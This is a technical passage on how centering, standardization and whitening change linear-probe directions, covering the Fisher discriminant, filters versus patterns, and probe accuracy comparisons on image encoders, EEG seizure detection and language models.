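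Unit-norm rescaling changes the mean difference, and a large common offset makes the change worse. For example, two classes at (100, 0) and (103, 4) have a raw mean difference of (3, 4). After rescaling, they are at (1, 0) and (0.9992, 0.0388), and the mean difference points almost exactly along the second dimension. Rescaling has removed the part of the mean difference along the offset, because moving along the offset mostly changes a vector's length. Centering before rescaling avoids this. The rescaled probe's score is v·h/‖h‖ + c, which has the same sign as v·h + c‖h‖, so its boundary in raw coordinates is curved unless c is zero.

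### From the mean difference to the Fisher discriminant

Let W be a matrix that whitens the within-class covariance S, so WSWᵀ = I. If W is invertible, it follows that WᵀW = S⁻¹. The mean difference of the whitened data is WΔ, and its score for a whitened example is

(WΔ)·(Wh) = ΔᵀWᵀWh = (S⁻¹Δ)·h,

apart from a constant if the researcher also centers. The mean difference after within-class whitening is therefore the Fisher discriminant, written in other coordinates. ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening give different vectors WΔ, but WᵀW is the same for all of them, so they return the same raw direction.

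In practice, researchers often whiten with the total covariance Σ, which they can compute without labels. It includes the separation between the classes:

Σ = S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a term like ΔΔᵀ, yields

Σ⁻¹Δ = S⁻¹Δ / (1 + π(1 − π)D²), where D² = ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ.

D is the distance between the class means along the Fisher direction, measured in within-class standard deviations. With two classes, using the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance changes the length of the vector but not its direction, as long as Σ comes from the same data as Δ. If the covariance comes from other text, the direction generally changes.

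The choice between total and within-class statistics affects the direction that standardization returns. The total variance of dimension j is its within-class variance plus π(1 − π)Δⱼ². If the classes are balanced and their means in dimension j are 10 within-class standard deviations apart, the total variance is 26 times the within-class variance. Dividing by the total rather than the within-class variance therefore reduces the weight of the dimensions that best separate the classes.

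The within-class and total covariances can also give different probe directions when there are too few examples to invert either matrix. A researcher can still use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it has variance. With the within-class covariance, the probe lies in the span of the directions in which members of a class vary. If Δ has a part outside that span, the probe from the total covariance is proportional to that part. The two probes are then perpendicular, although with enough data they would have the same direction.

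Least squares gives the same direction. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove a corollary for features with mean zero and total covariance I, and two equally common classes labeled 1 and −1. The best least-squares probe then has offset zero and weights Δ/2. These weights are the inverse covariance, here I, times the average of label times activation, here ½m₁ − ½m₀. The probe therefore uses the same axis as a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class mean. If the classes are unequally common, the weights become 2π(1 − π)Δ and the offset becomes 2π − 1, but the axis stays the same.

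Unpenalized least squares with a unique optimum gives the same predictions on raw and whitened inputs, so this result also means that the raw probe points along the Fisher discriminant. With plenty of data, fitting least squares to raw activations therefore corrects for the covariance without whitening. The nearest-mean classifier corrects for it only if one whitens the activations first or, as Luthra and colleagues note, measures distances with the Mahalanobis metric, which uses the inverse covariance.

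### A family of directions between the two

Since S is usually singular or poorly estimated, Sadeghi and Becker use a regularized family of unit vectors,

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δ, with λ > 0.

This is the shrinkage from the previous section with γ = λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. It therefore also approaches the mean difference as λ grows and, if S is invertible, the Fisher discriminant as λ goes to zero. Sadeghi and Becker built it to compare the best direction for probing with the best one for steering.

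Between the two ends, λ acts as a soft threshold on variance. Up to a common factor, w_λ is Δ with its component along each eigenvector of S multiplied by λ/(e + λ), where e is the eigenvalue. This leaves the mean difference nearly unchanged along directions with variance far below λ and removes most of it along directions with variance far above λ.

Penalized least squares gives the same family of directions. Minimizing the average squared error plus λ‖w‖² gives a weight vector proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, replacing Σ with S changes only the vector's length. Tuning the L2 penalty of a least-squares probe on raw activations therefore also moves its direction between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference.

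The angle between Δ and S⁻¹Δ depends on how unequal the variances are. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the two directions coincide when the within-class variation is the same in every direction, and stay close when the regularized covariance has a moderate condition number. The Kantorovich inequality implies that the cosine between them is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the condition number of S. This bound is 0.8 for κ = 4 but only 0.02 for κ = 10,000, so with very unequal variances the two directions can be almost perpendicular.

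### Two worked examples

In both examples, the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The AUROC of a direction w is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and

d = w·Δ / √(wᵀSw)

is the separation of the scores in within-class standard deviations.

Example A has uncorrelated dimensions with within-class standard deviations of 100 and 1, and the mean difference is (10, 2). The classes are 0.1 standard deviations apart in dimension 1, but 2 standard deviations apart in dimension 2. The raw mean difference nevertheless gives dimension 1 five times the weight of dimension 2. When activations are projected onto it, the classes' average scores differ by 104, but the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1,000, so the AUROC is 0.53, barely above chance. Standardization divides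 each entry of the mean difference by that dimension's variance, which almost removes dimension 1 and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

Example B has two dimensions with within-class variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the mean difference is (1, 0). Dimension 2 has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it contains no information about the label. The mean difference gives it zero weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. Standardization doesn't help, because a zero entry stays zero when the dimensions are rescaled.

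Whitening helps in example B because dimension 2 predicts most of the noise in dimension 1. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9), so it subtracts 0.9 times dimension 2 from dimension 1. This reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.19 without reducing the class difference. The separation rises from 1 to 2.29 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to 0.95.

The table gives each direction in raw coordinates, scaled so that its largest entry is 1.

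| Direction | Example A | AUROC | Example B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, raw | (1, 0.2) | 0.53 | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| Mean difference, standardized | (0.001, 1) | 0.92 | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| w_λ with λ = τ, raw | (1, 0.6) | 0.53 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 |
| Mean difference, whitened within classes | (0.0005, 1) | 0.92 | (1, −0.9) | 0.95 |

The row for w_λ shows a risk of regularizing before standardizing, which is that a single dimension with very high variance can disable a covariance correction whose strength depends on the average variance. In example B, λ = τ achieves more than half of the possible improvement. In example A it achieves almost none, because the variance of dimension 1 raises τ to about 5,000. The variance of dimension 2 is negligible compared with τ, and the correction reduces the weight of dimension 1 by only a factor of three. Either setting λ = 1 or standardizing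 first gives 0.92.

### Mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use both the mean difference Δ and its corrected version S⁻¹Δ. They look for a direction that separates true from false statements in the activations of LLaMA-2 models, using datasets of simple sentences such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Their mass-mean probe scores an activation h by Δᵀh. For test data that resemble the training data, they replace this score with ΔᵀS⁻¹h, the Fisher discriminant.

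Marks and Tegmark were motivated by a weakness of logistic regression. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. If the unrelated feature varies among both true and false statements, a logistic probe tilts away from that feature's direction. This reduces interference and improves classification, but the probe no longer points along the truth direction. The mean difference still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes. Otherwise, it includes some of the unrelated feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained on statements together with their negations, so that features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other would cancel.

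The corrected probe tilts the same way as logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds exactly the direction S⁻¹Δ. The mass-mean approach has the advantage of keeping both Δ, as an estimate of the feature's direction, and S⁻¹Δ, for classification.

They use the correction only on data like the training data, because it requires the covariance of the data being classified. They fitted each probe on 80% of a dataset, used the corrected version on the other 20%, and used the plain mean difference on all other datasets. Example B shows how the correction can fail on different data. Suppose new data have the same class means, but the correlation between the dimensions is zero instead of 0.9. Dimension 2 no longer measures the noise in dimension 1, so subtracting it only adds noise. The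 AUROC of the corrected probe falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and with a correlation of −0.9 it falls to 0.65. The AUROC of the plain mean difference is 0.76 at all three correlations.

The plain version doesn't always transfer better. In example A, it would be close to useless on any dataset with similar variances, and the correction would remain valuable as long as dimension 1 kept its high variance. Which version transfers better depends on whether the covariance changes between datasets, and in which directions. Differences in variance between dimensions may well be more stable than correlations that arise from a particular dataset's topics, but we can't tell from the algebra whether they are.

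### Converting directions to raw coordinates

A direction fitted on prepared activations can serve as reading weights, which turn an activation into a score, or as a displacement added to the activations, for example to steer the model. Each use has its own conversion rule.

For standardized inputs, reading weights v become vⱼ/σⱼ in raw coordinates, as the previous section derived. A displacement δ becomes σⱼδⱼ, because moving the standardized value by δⱼ requires moving the raw value by σⱼ times as much. For any invertible preparation x = A(h − μ), the rules are

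- reading weights: w = Aᵀv
- displacement: δ_raw = A⁻¹δ

Together they preserve the effect of a displacement on the score, since (Aᵀv)·(A⁻¹δ) = v·δ.

In example A, dividing by the within-class standard deviations turns the mean difference into (0.1, 2). If we treat this vector as reading weights, it becomes (0.001, 2) in raw coordinates, which is the Fisher discriminant. If we treat it as a displacement, it becomes (10, 2), the raw mean difference. These two directions are 79 degrees apart. Standardization therefore changes the mean difference when we use it as a probe, but not when we use it as a steering vector and convert it back correctly.

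For a pure rotation, Aᵀ equals A⁻¹, so the two rules agree. If all dimensions share one scale factor, the rules still give the same direction. They differ when a preparation stretches some directions more than others. Converting back from ZCA-whitened coordinates multiplies reading weights by Σ^(−1/2) and displacements by Σ^(1/2). In a direction with a variance of one millionth, these factors are 1,000 and 1/1,000.

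Sadeghi and Becker apply the same rules between language models. They fit one linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and another from B's to A's. To transfer a steering vector from A to B, they use the A-to-B map; for a probe, they use the transpose of the B-to-A map.

Even a correctly converted probe can be hard to interpret. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that dividing by the standard deviations gives large raw weights to coordinates that barely vary. Suppose a standardized probe has weights of 1 and 0.1 on two dimensions with standard deviations of 100 and 0.01. The raw weights are 0.01 and 10, so the raw direction points almost entirely along the second dimension, which is nearly constant. Someone who removes this direction from the activations to test whether the model uses it will therefore change very little.

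Jiang checks for this by comparing the activations' average squared projection onto the probe direction with their average squared projection onto random directions. In most cases, the value for the probe direction was tens of times larger. The ratio averaged only 1.0 in a pretrained Mamba model (not a transformer) fine-tuned to track whether a binary string has an odd number of ones. Removing the probe direction from that model's activations reduced accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang disregards such tests whenever the ratio is below three, so does not count this result as evidence that the model ignores the information.

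### Filters and patterns

The difference between reading weights and displacements has a counterpart in neuroscience. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how the measurements change with the signal. A brain-computer interface needs a good filter, while a surgeon who wants to know which tissue supports a function needs the pattern.

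Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is absent from the second channel. Reading the filter's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly place half of it in the second channel. In another example, the optimal filter is proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the channel that has it.

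To obtain a pattern from a filter, Haufe and colleagues multiply the filter by the covariance of the data. The reason is short. Write the centered activations as h = a·s + ε, where s = w·h is the filter's score, a is the pattern, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. The covariance of h with s is then a times the variance of s. It is also Σw, because s is w·h. Therefore

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

For the Fisher discriminant, Sadeghi and Becker show that this recovers the mean difference:

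ΣS⁻¹Δ = (S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ)S⁻¹Δ = (1 + π(1 − π)D²)Δ.

In example B, the filter is (1, −0.9) and Σ has the rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying Σ by the filter gives (0.44, 0), which points along the mean difference (1, 0). The negative weight on dimension 2 disappears because it only cancelled noise.

The formula gives the pattern of the probe's score, which matches the pattern of the label only if the probe is good enough. In example B, multiplying the mean difference by Σ gives (1.25, 0.9), which wrongly suggests that dimension 2 varies with the label. Dimension 2 actually varies with this probe's score, because the two dimensions share noise. The mean difference is already the pattern of a binary label, so it does not need to be multiplied by Σ. Haufe and colleagues note that computing the covariance of each channel with the label, without fitting a filter, gives the same pattern as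 unpenalized least squares followed by the conversion.

Haufe and colleagues say that one can interpret filter weights directly if the channels are uncorrelated. Each pattern entry is then the filter entry times that channel's variance, so the two vectors have the same zeros and the same signs, but the relative sizes of their entries can differ greatly. Example A is nearly of this kind, with a filter of (0.001, 2) and a pattern of (10, 2). The two vectors point in the same direction for every probe only if the variances are also equal, as they are after whitening. This is why Luthra and colleagues' least-squares probe coincides with the axis between the class means.

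In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues tested the distinction in image classifiers using concept activation vectors, which are directions meant to represent a concept such as a ruler in a medical photograph. Researchers usually take these directions from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the pattern instead, which for a binary concept is the mean difference. Some later work, such as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), has adopted this approach.

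The true direction came from comparing activations for pairs of images with and without a concept, made for example by adding a timestamp to skin photographs or brightening X-rays of hands. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier, although the classifier weights separated the images better than the pattern did. Rescaling the features before fitting brought the classifier weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern remained closer under every preparation tested. The comparison favors the pattern somewhat, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

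Marks and Tegmark's evidence avoids this bias because they measured the effect on the model's output. They shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each probe's direction to make the model label false statements as true. A score of 1 means the model labeled false statements as true as confidently as it did true statements. The mean difference fitted on the city sentences scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although their probes classified the test statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression was more effective at making true statements appear false.

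## Accuracy comparisons on image and signal encoders

Researchers use linear probes to measure the quality of image encoders. Most of the encoders in this section are self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled data. To compare two encoders, researchers usually freeze both, fit a linear classifier to each one's outputs on ImageNet (1.2 million labeled training images in 1,000 categories), and report how often the classifier's highest-scoring category is correct on validation images.

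Standardizing an encoder's outputs before fitting a linear probe can change the probe's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Most of the large differences reflect how well the probe was trained, not what the outputs contain.

### Batch normalization as standardization

Image researchers usually standardize with a batch normalization layer. During training, the layer subtracts each dimension's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. It usually then applies a learned scale and shift to each dimension. Without them, the layer just standardizes, using statistics from the batch instead of the whole dataset. At test time, it uses running averages of the batch statistics from training, so every test example gets the same affine map.

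For large batches, the two kinds of statistics are nearly equal. The standard error of a batch mean is σ/√n, which is about 3% of the dimension's standard deviation for a batch of 1,024 and 0.8% for one of 16,384. Omitting the learned scale and shift loses nothing in principle, because the linear classifier that follows can absorb both.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) is an image encoder from 2021 that learns by reconstructing images with most of their patches hidden. Its evaluation used a batch normalization layer between the frozen encoder and the linear classifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) says that this layer was meant to reduce the need to search for a good learning rate, and that most other self-supervised methods did not use one.

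### Seven encoders under three recipes

Lee and colleagues tested how much the comparison between encoders depends on the recipe for training the probe. They used published weights for six self-supervised encoders and DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. All seven are vision transformers, and all are the small version except MAE, which was available only in a larger one. They fit probes to each encoder with the recipes from DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE, so each of these three names refers to both an encoder and a recipe.

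| Recipe | Epochs | Batch size | Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 100 | 1,024 | SGD | 0.001 | none | no |
| MoCo v3 | 90 | 4,096 | SGD | 3 | none | no |
| MAE | 90 | 16,384 | LARS | 0.1 | none | yes |

SGD is gradient descent on one batch at a time, and LARS is a variant for very large batches. Lee and colleagues also ran the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes with an added normalization layer whose scale was fixed at 1 and shift at 0. The next table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

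| Encoder | DINO recipe | DINO recipe, normalized | MoCo v3 recipe | MoCo v3 recipe, normalized | MAE recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 79.43 | 79.33 | 78.85 | 78.83 | 79.23 |
| Mugs | 77.94 | 77.53 | 72.42 | 76.03 | 77.67 |
| iBOT | 77.83 | 77.18 | 71.48 | 75.90 | 76.87 |
| MSN | 76.63 | 76.76 | 73.68 | 75.56 | 76.31 |
| DINO | 76.86 | 76.27 | 70.53 | 75.26 | 75.91 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.10 | 73.20 | 72.10 | 72.91 |
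| MAE | 32.30 | 67.40 | 59.09 | 67.35 | 67.27 |

Under the DINO recipe, normalization raises MAE's accuracy from 32.30% to 67.40% and MoCo v3's from 47.84% to 73.10%. The other five encoders change by less than 0.7 points, and DINO itself falls from 76.86% to 76.27%. MoCo v3 also does a little better without normalization under its own recipe. This makes sense because each method's developers searched extensively for settings that suit their own encoder's raw outputs, and those settings can work poorly on a different encoder.

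Without normalization, the ranking of the encoders depends on the recipe. The DINO encoder scores 29.0 points higher than MoCo v3 under the DINO recipe but 2.7 points lower under the MoCo v3 recipe. MSN ranks fourth among the self-supervised encoders under the DINO recipe and first under the MoCo v3 recipe. With normalization, all three recipes produce the ranking in the table, and DINO leads MoCo v3 by 3.0 to 3.2 points.

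The normalized ranking also matches the ranking from a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each image by its 20 most similar training images and has no weights to train. This supports the ranking, but not the sizes of the gaps. The nearest-neighbor classifier reaches only 27.3% accuracy on MAE, and because it relies on distances, its results depend on the units of the activations too.

Each team reported its own encoder under its own recipe, which gave 77.0% for DINO, 73.2% for MoCo v3 and 68.0% for MAE. The differences between these scores are close to the normalized ones, so the published scores were less misleading than the raw columns suggest. Without normalization, a shared recipe can favor the encoder it was designed for, so it is not always fairer than separate recipes.

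### Penalty or unfinished training

An L2 penalty (usually called weight decay in neural-network training) could produce gaps like these, but none of the recipes uses one, so the optimizer is the remaining explanation.

Without a penalty, the raw and normalized probes should have the same optimum here. This is because ImageNet has far more training images than these encoders have output dimensions, and with 1,000 categories and accuracies below 80%, the classes almost certainly overlap. A fully trained probe on MAE's raw outputs should therefore make about the same predictions as one on the normalized outputs. The raw probe scored 35 points lower because its training did not reach the optimum, not because MAE's outputs lacked the information.

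The effect of the learning rate fits this explanation. MAE's raw accuracy rises from 32.30% under the DINO recipe to 59.09% under the MoCo v3 recipe, whose listed learning rate is 3,000 times as high. This rise is consistent with the DINO recipe stopping before it has fitted the low-variance directions. The same change lowers DINO's raw accuracy by 6.3 points, perhaps because the higher rate makes training unstable along its high-variance directions.

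The recipes also differ in other ways. For small transformers, the DINO recipe joins the outputs of the last four layers, while the MoCo v3 recipe uses only the last layer. But after normalization, DINO's accuracy differs by only 1.0 point between the two recipes, so these other differences probably explain little of the 6.3 points.

Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to the variances, because the classifier's offset can absorb any difference in means. The offset does so at the optimum, but a large mean also slows gradient descent, even with a free offset. Their experiment can't separate the two causes, since batch normalization removes both. A run with centering alone would have separated them.

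Unfinished probe training can also distort conclusions about how to build an encoder. Mugs is trained on three tasks, and Lee and colleagues trained versions of it with some tasks removed. Under the DINO recipe, the full version scored 74.97%, and a version trained only to compare groups of similar images scored 31.33%. Under the MAE recipe, the scores were 74.44% and 66.36%. The two missing tasks thus appear to add about 44 points under the DINO recipe but only 8 under the MAE recipe. The MAE recipe changes the optimizer as well as the normalization, but the pattern closely resembles that of the MAE encoder.

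### More encoders and smaller datasets

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared 26 encoders on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. (This is a different Marks from the co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*.) For each type of evaluation, they used one typical set of training settings from the literature for all the encoders. They fit every linear probe with and without batch normalization.

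The table shows three of the encoders, all ResNet-50 networks. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without and with normalization. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, Caltech-256 contains larger photographs of 256 kinds, and CUB contains photographs of birds, which the probe classifies by species.

| Encoder | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
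| Jigsaw | 28.6 / 32.5 | 27.4 / 36.7 | 29.2 / 42.4 | 5.1 / 7.8 |
| SimCLR | 66.9 / 68.1 | 33.5 / 50.9 | 70.4 / 79.9 | 18.9 / 37.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 60.0 / 70.4 | 29.3 / 66.5 | 39.0 / 84.0 | 13.0 / 45.6 |

Normalization reverses the ranking of SimCLR and MoCo v2 on all four datasets. On Caltech-256, SimCLR's accuracy is 31.4 points higher than MoCo v2's without normalization and 4.1 points lower with it. On the same dataset, normalization raises the accuracy of SimSiam, another encoder, from 7.8% to 83.9%, so judging SimSiam by its accuracy without normalization would greatly underestimate what it had learned about everyday objects.

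Marks and colleagues report that normalization neither helps nor harms some encoders, such as DINO, but helps others a lot, especially those trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. They describe the outputs of the strongly affected encoders, including SimSiam and MaskFeat, as unscaled. With normalization, the 26 encoders rank in almost the same order on ImageNet under a linear probe as under a nearest-neighbor classifier (a rank correlation of 0.99).

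For SimCLR, normalization adds 1.2 points on ImageNet but 17.4 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. A likely reason is that training takes fewer steps on the smaller dataset, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Fine-tuning, which trains the whole network along with the classifier, gives better evidence for the role of training length. Given enough time, the network could in principle learn to rescale its own outputs, which should make normalization unnecessary. When Marks and colleagues fine-tuned SimSiam on 1% of ImageNet's training images, normalization raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 40.2%. With 10% of the images, the gain was only 8 points, from 53.7% to 61.7%. For MaskFeat, they likewise found a large effect on datasets that allowed few training steps and a small one on datasets that allowed many.

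Normalizing the probe's input for only one encoder in a comparison makes it unclear how much of the accuracy difference comes from the encoders themselves. In *StableRep*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder entirely on synthetic images generated from the captions of the CC12M dataset. For StableRep's ImageNet probe, they placed batch normalization without learned scale or shift before the classifier. After 35 epochs of pretraining, StableRep reached 73.5%, compared with 70.3% for CLIP, which learned from the same captions and their real images.

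Tian and colleagues mention the normalization layer only for StableRep, so some of the 3.2-point lead may come from the probe. Lee and colleagues found that normalization alone added more than 3.2 points for four of the seven encoders under the MoCo v3 recipe. Probing both encoders with the same layer would show how much of the lead is due to the synthetic images.

These image results are all from 2023 and 2024, so they are outdated as rankings of encoders. But the explanation that training was unfinished doesn't depend on the encoder.

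### Seizure detection from brain recordings

The same problem appeared in 2026 in encoders for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Dani and Liebe's method adapts a pretrained EEG encoder to a new dataset by continuing self-supervised training of its last block on unlabeled recordings from that dataset. It then fits a linear probe to detect seizures. On CHB-MIT, a public EEG dataset, they had reported that adaptation raised the probe's AUROC by 0.36 for the encoder BIOT and 0.30 for CBraMod.

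Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, traced the reported gains mainly to the released code. By default, it adapted an encoder with random weights instead of the pretrained one, and its probe for CBraMod read the wrong layer with dropout switched on. Correcting these problems removed the large gains on the original split. Some smaller gains for BIOT remained on other splits, but they depended on how the probe was prepared and trained.

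Their basic recipe trained the probe for 10 epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0004. They also used this recipe on standardized features. They then tuned the probe on raw features, choosing among 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and training for up to 500 epochs, with early stopping on validation data. The table gives the AUROC of unadapted BIOT and the gain from adaptation. Siena is a second collection, with 14 patients. The results are averages over five splits of the patients into training and test groups, except in the last row.

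| Test data | Unadapted, raw | Unadapted, standardized | Gain, raw | Gain, standardized | Gain, raw and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 0.651 | 0.723 | +0.019 | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| Siena | 0.513 | 0.686 | +0.092 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Siena, filtered signal | 0.698 | 0.733 | +0.041 | +0.019 | −0.001 |
| CHB-MIT, original split | 0.550 | 0.791 | −0.006 | +0.002 | +0.009 |

On Siena, the raw probe on unadapted BIOT had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance, and adaptation seemed to help by 0.092. Standardizing the features and tuning the raw probe each cut this gain to 0.017. Tuning also raised the raw probe's AUROC on unadapted BIOT to 0.736, more than standardization achieved under the short recipe. The features therefore contained the information before adaptation, which mostly made it easier for an undertrained probe to find. Separately, 58 of 90 raw probes did best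 on validation data in their last epoch, which also suggests that the short recipe stopped too soon.

When Johny and Sankoorikal adapted BIOT to random noise instead of EEG, the short raw recipe still showed a gain of 0.076 on Siena, so most of the apparent gain there did not require adapting to real EEG.

The choice of probe recipe also affected a comparison between pretrained and random weights. On the original CHB-MIT split, the short recipe on raw features gave BIOT an AUROC of 0.901 with random weights and only 0.550 with pretrained ones. The random encoder's features were several times larger, so a probe could use them with smaller weights and needed less training. Standardizing the features changed the scores to 0.884 and 0.791, and logistic regression on standardized features gave 0.891 and 0.840. The gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.05. The split has only two test patients, so even the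 remaining gap is weak evidence about other people.

### Probes trained to convergence

Even the tuned probes may not have finished training. In 86% of the searches, the best learning rate or weight decay was at the edge of the range tested, so a wider range might have given better probes. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore fit logistic regressions with an L2 penalty until the gradient of the training objective was nearly zero. They fit these to raw and standardized features, on the Siena splits and on the original CHB-MIT split with the input scaling that BIOT had used in pretraining. They chose the penalty strength separately for each fit, using only validation data, and all 840 candidate fits converged.

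On the CHB-MIT split with BIOT's own input scaling, the short recipe on raw features showed a gain of 0.088 from adaptation, but both encoders scored below chance (0.419 adapted, 0.331 unadapted). With converged probes, the gain was 0.002 on raw features and 0.006 on standardized ones, so both led to the same conclusion about adaptation.

The Siena results are less certain. In eight comparisons across both settings, Johny and Sankoorikal tested the adapted encoder against either the unadapted one or the one adapted to noise. None showed an improvement. Five supported a difference of less than 0.03 in either direction, but the other three, all on Siena, were inconclusive, and the widest interval included a gain of 0.108. With only 14 patients, the Siena comparisons could easily miss a moderate benefit of adaptation.

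The L2 penalty's effect depends on the units even when the probe converges, so the separate tuning still mattered. Of the 120 selected probes, 39 used the strongest available penalty (C = 0.0001), 6 used the weakest (C = 100), and only 35 used scikit-learn's default of C = 1.

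## Accuracy comparisons on language models

Standardizing a language model's activations has raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points in some layers and barely changed it in others. Whitening has lowered accuracy in almost every published comparison. As with image encoders, these results depend heavily on the classifier and how researchers train it.

### Standardized word vectors

Sajjad and colleagues compared raw and standardized activations in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2, four older language models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions each. They recorded each word's activations in 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences, standardized them, and averaged them into one vector per word and layer. They then trained a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, on these vectors for six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

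The table gives the accuracy, in percent, with raw and standardized activations for two of the tasks. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The averages cover the embedding layer and the 12 layers after it.

| Model | QNLI, embedding layer | QNLI, last layer | QNLI, average | SST-2, average |
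|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 80.8 | 80.9 / 81.1 | 89.0 / 89.1 |
| RoBERTa | 81.7 / 82.4 | 73.2 / 81.4 | 79.6 / 81.8 | 88.5 / 89.7 |
| XLNet | 69.6 / 80.7 | 66.6 / 82.2 | 77.4 / 81.3 | 89.1 / 89.4 |
| GPT-2 | 80.4 / 80.5 | 63.8 / 79.6 | 67.8 / 80.7 | 88.7 / 89.0 |

On QNLI, standardization barely changes BERT's accuracy but raises GPT-2's average by 13 points. On raw vectors, GPT-2's accuracy falls from 80.4% at the embedding layer to between 63.8% and 70.7% in all later layers. After standardization, every layer scores between 79.6% and 81.7%, so the drop on raw vectors doesn't mean that the later layers lose the relevant information.

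The gains are also large on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. At GPT-2's seventh layer, the correlation with human ratings rises from 0.25 to 0.82.

Accuracy on SST-2 changes much less. Sajjad and colleagues report differences within 1% and call them insignificant, but some of their per-layer differences are larger. Standardization raises accuracy from 85.3% to 88.5% at XLNet's embedding layer and from 84.7% to 88.1% at GPT-2's last layer. The test set has 872 sentences, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point, and most of the other differences are too small to interpret.

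The tasks may differ because single words often reveal a review's sentiment, whereas QNLI and STS-B require comparing two pieces of text. The BiLSTM reaches about 90% accuracy on SST-2 with raw vectors from GPT-2's middle layers, so the vectors' scale doesn't entirely prevent it from learning. Sajjad and colleagues didn't test why some tasks are more sensitive than others.

The gaps of up to 17 points must come from training, because standardization can't have added information. A BiLSTM starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix and adding an offset, and these could absorb the rescaling just as a linear probe's weights can, so the raw and standardized vectors allow the same predictions. The BiLSTM started from the same kind of initial weights and used the same training settings for every layer, and those weights and settings may suit some input scales much better than others.

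The pattern across layers supports this explanation. Sajjad and colleagues report very high variance in GPT-2's middle layers and high variance in XLNet's last layer, which are among the layers that gain most from standardization. RoBERTa's last layer has extremely low variance, yet it gains 8 points on QNLI. Both very large and very small inputs seem to reduce accuracy. Standardization changes the mean, the overall scale and the relative scale of the dimensions at once, so dividing every vector in a layer by one constant might have achieved much of the gain.

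Sajjad and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the mean and then removes the seven or so directions with the highest variance, leaving the others at their original scale. At GPT-2's sixth layer, this raised QNLI accuracy from 65.0% to 77.0%, compared with 81.6% for standardization. So a few dominant directions may account for much of the problem with relative scales in that layer. But at XLNet's eleventh layer, removing the top directions lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 65.7%, while standardization raised it to 82.1%. Averaged over tasks, the method never beat standardization, and combining the two was not consistently better than standardization alone.

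Standardization harmed RoBERTa's last two layers on word similarity tests, which compare the cosine between two word vectors with human ratings. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that it amplified noise because the activations in these layers vary so little. The same two layers improved on QNLI. The difference makes sense because a trained classifier can learn small weights for noisy dimensions, while a cosine weights every dimension equally.

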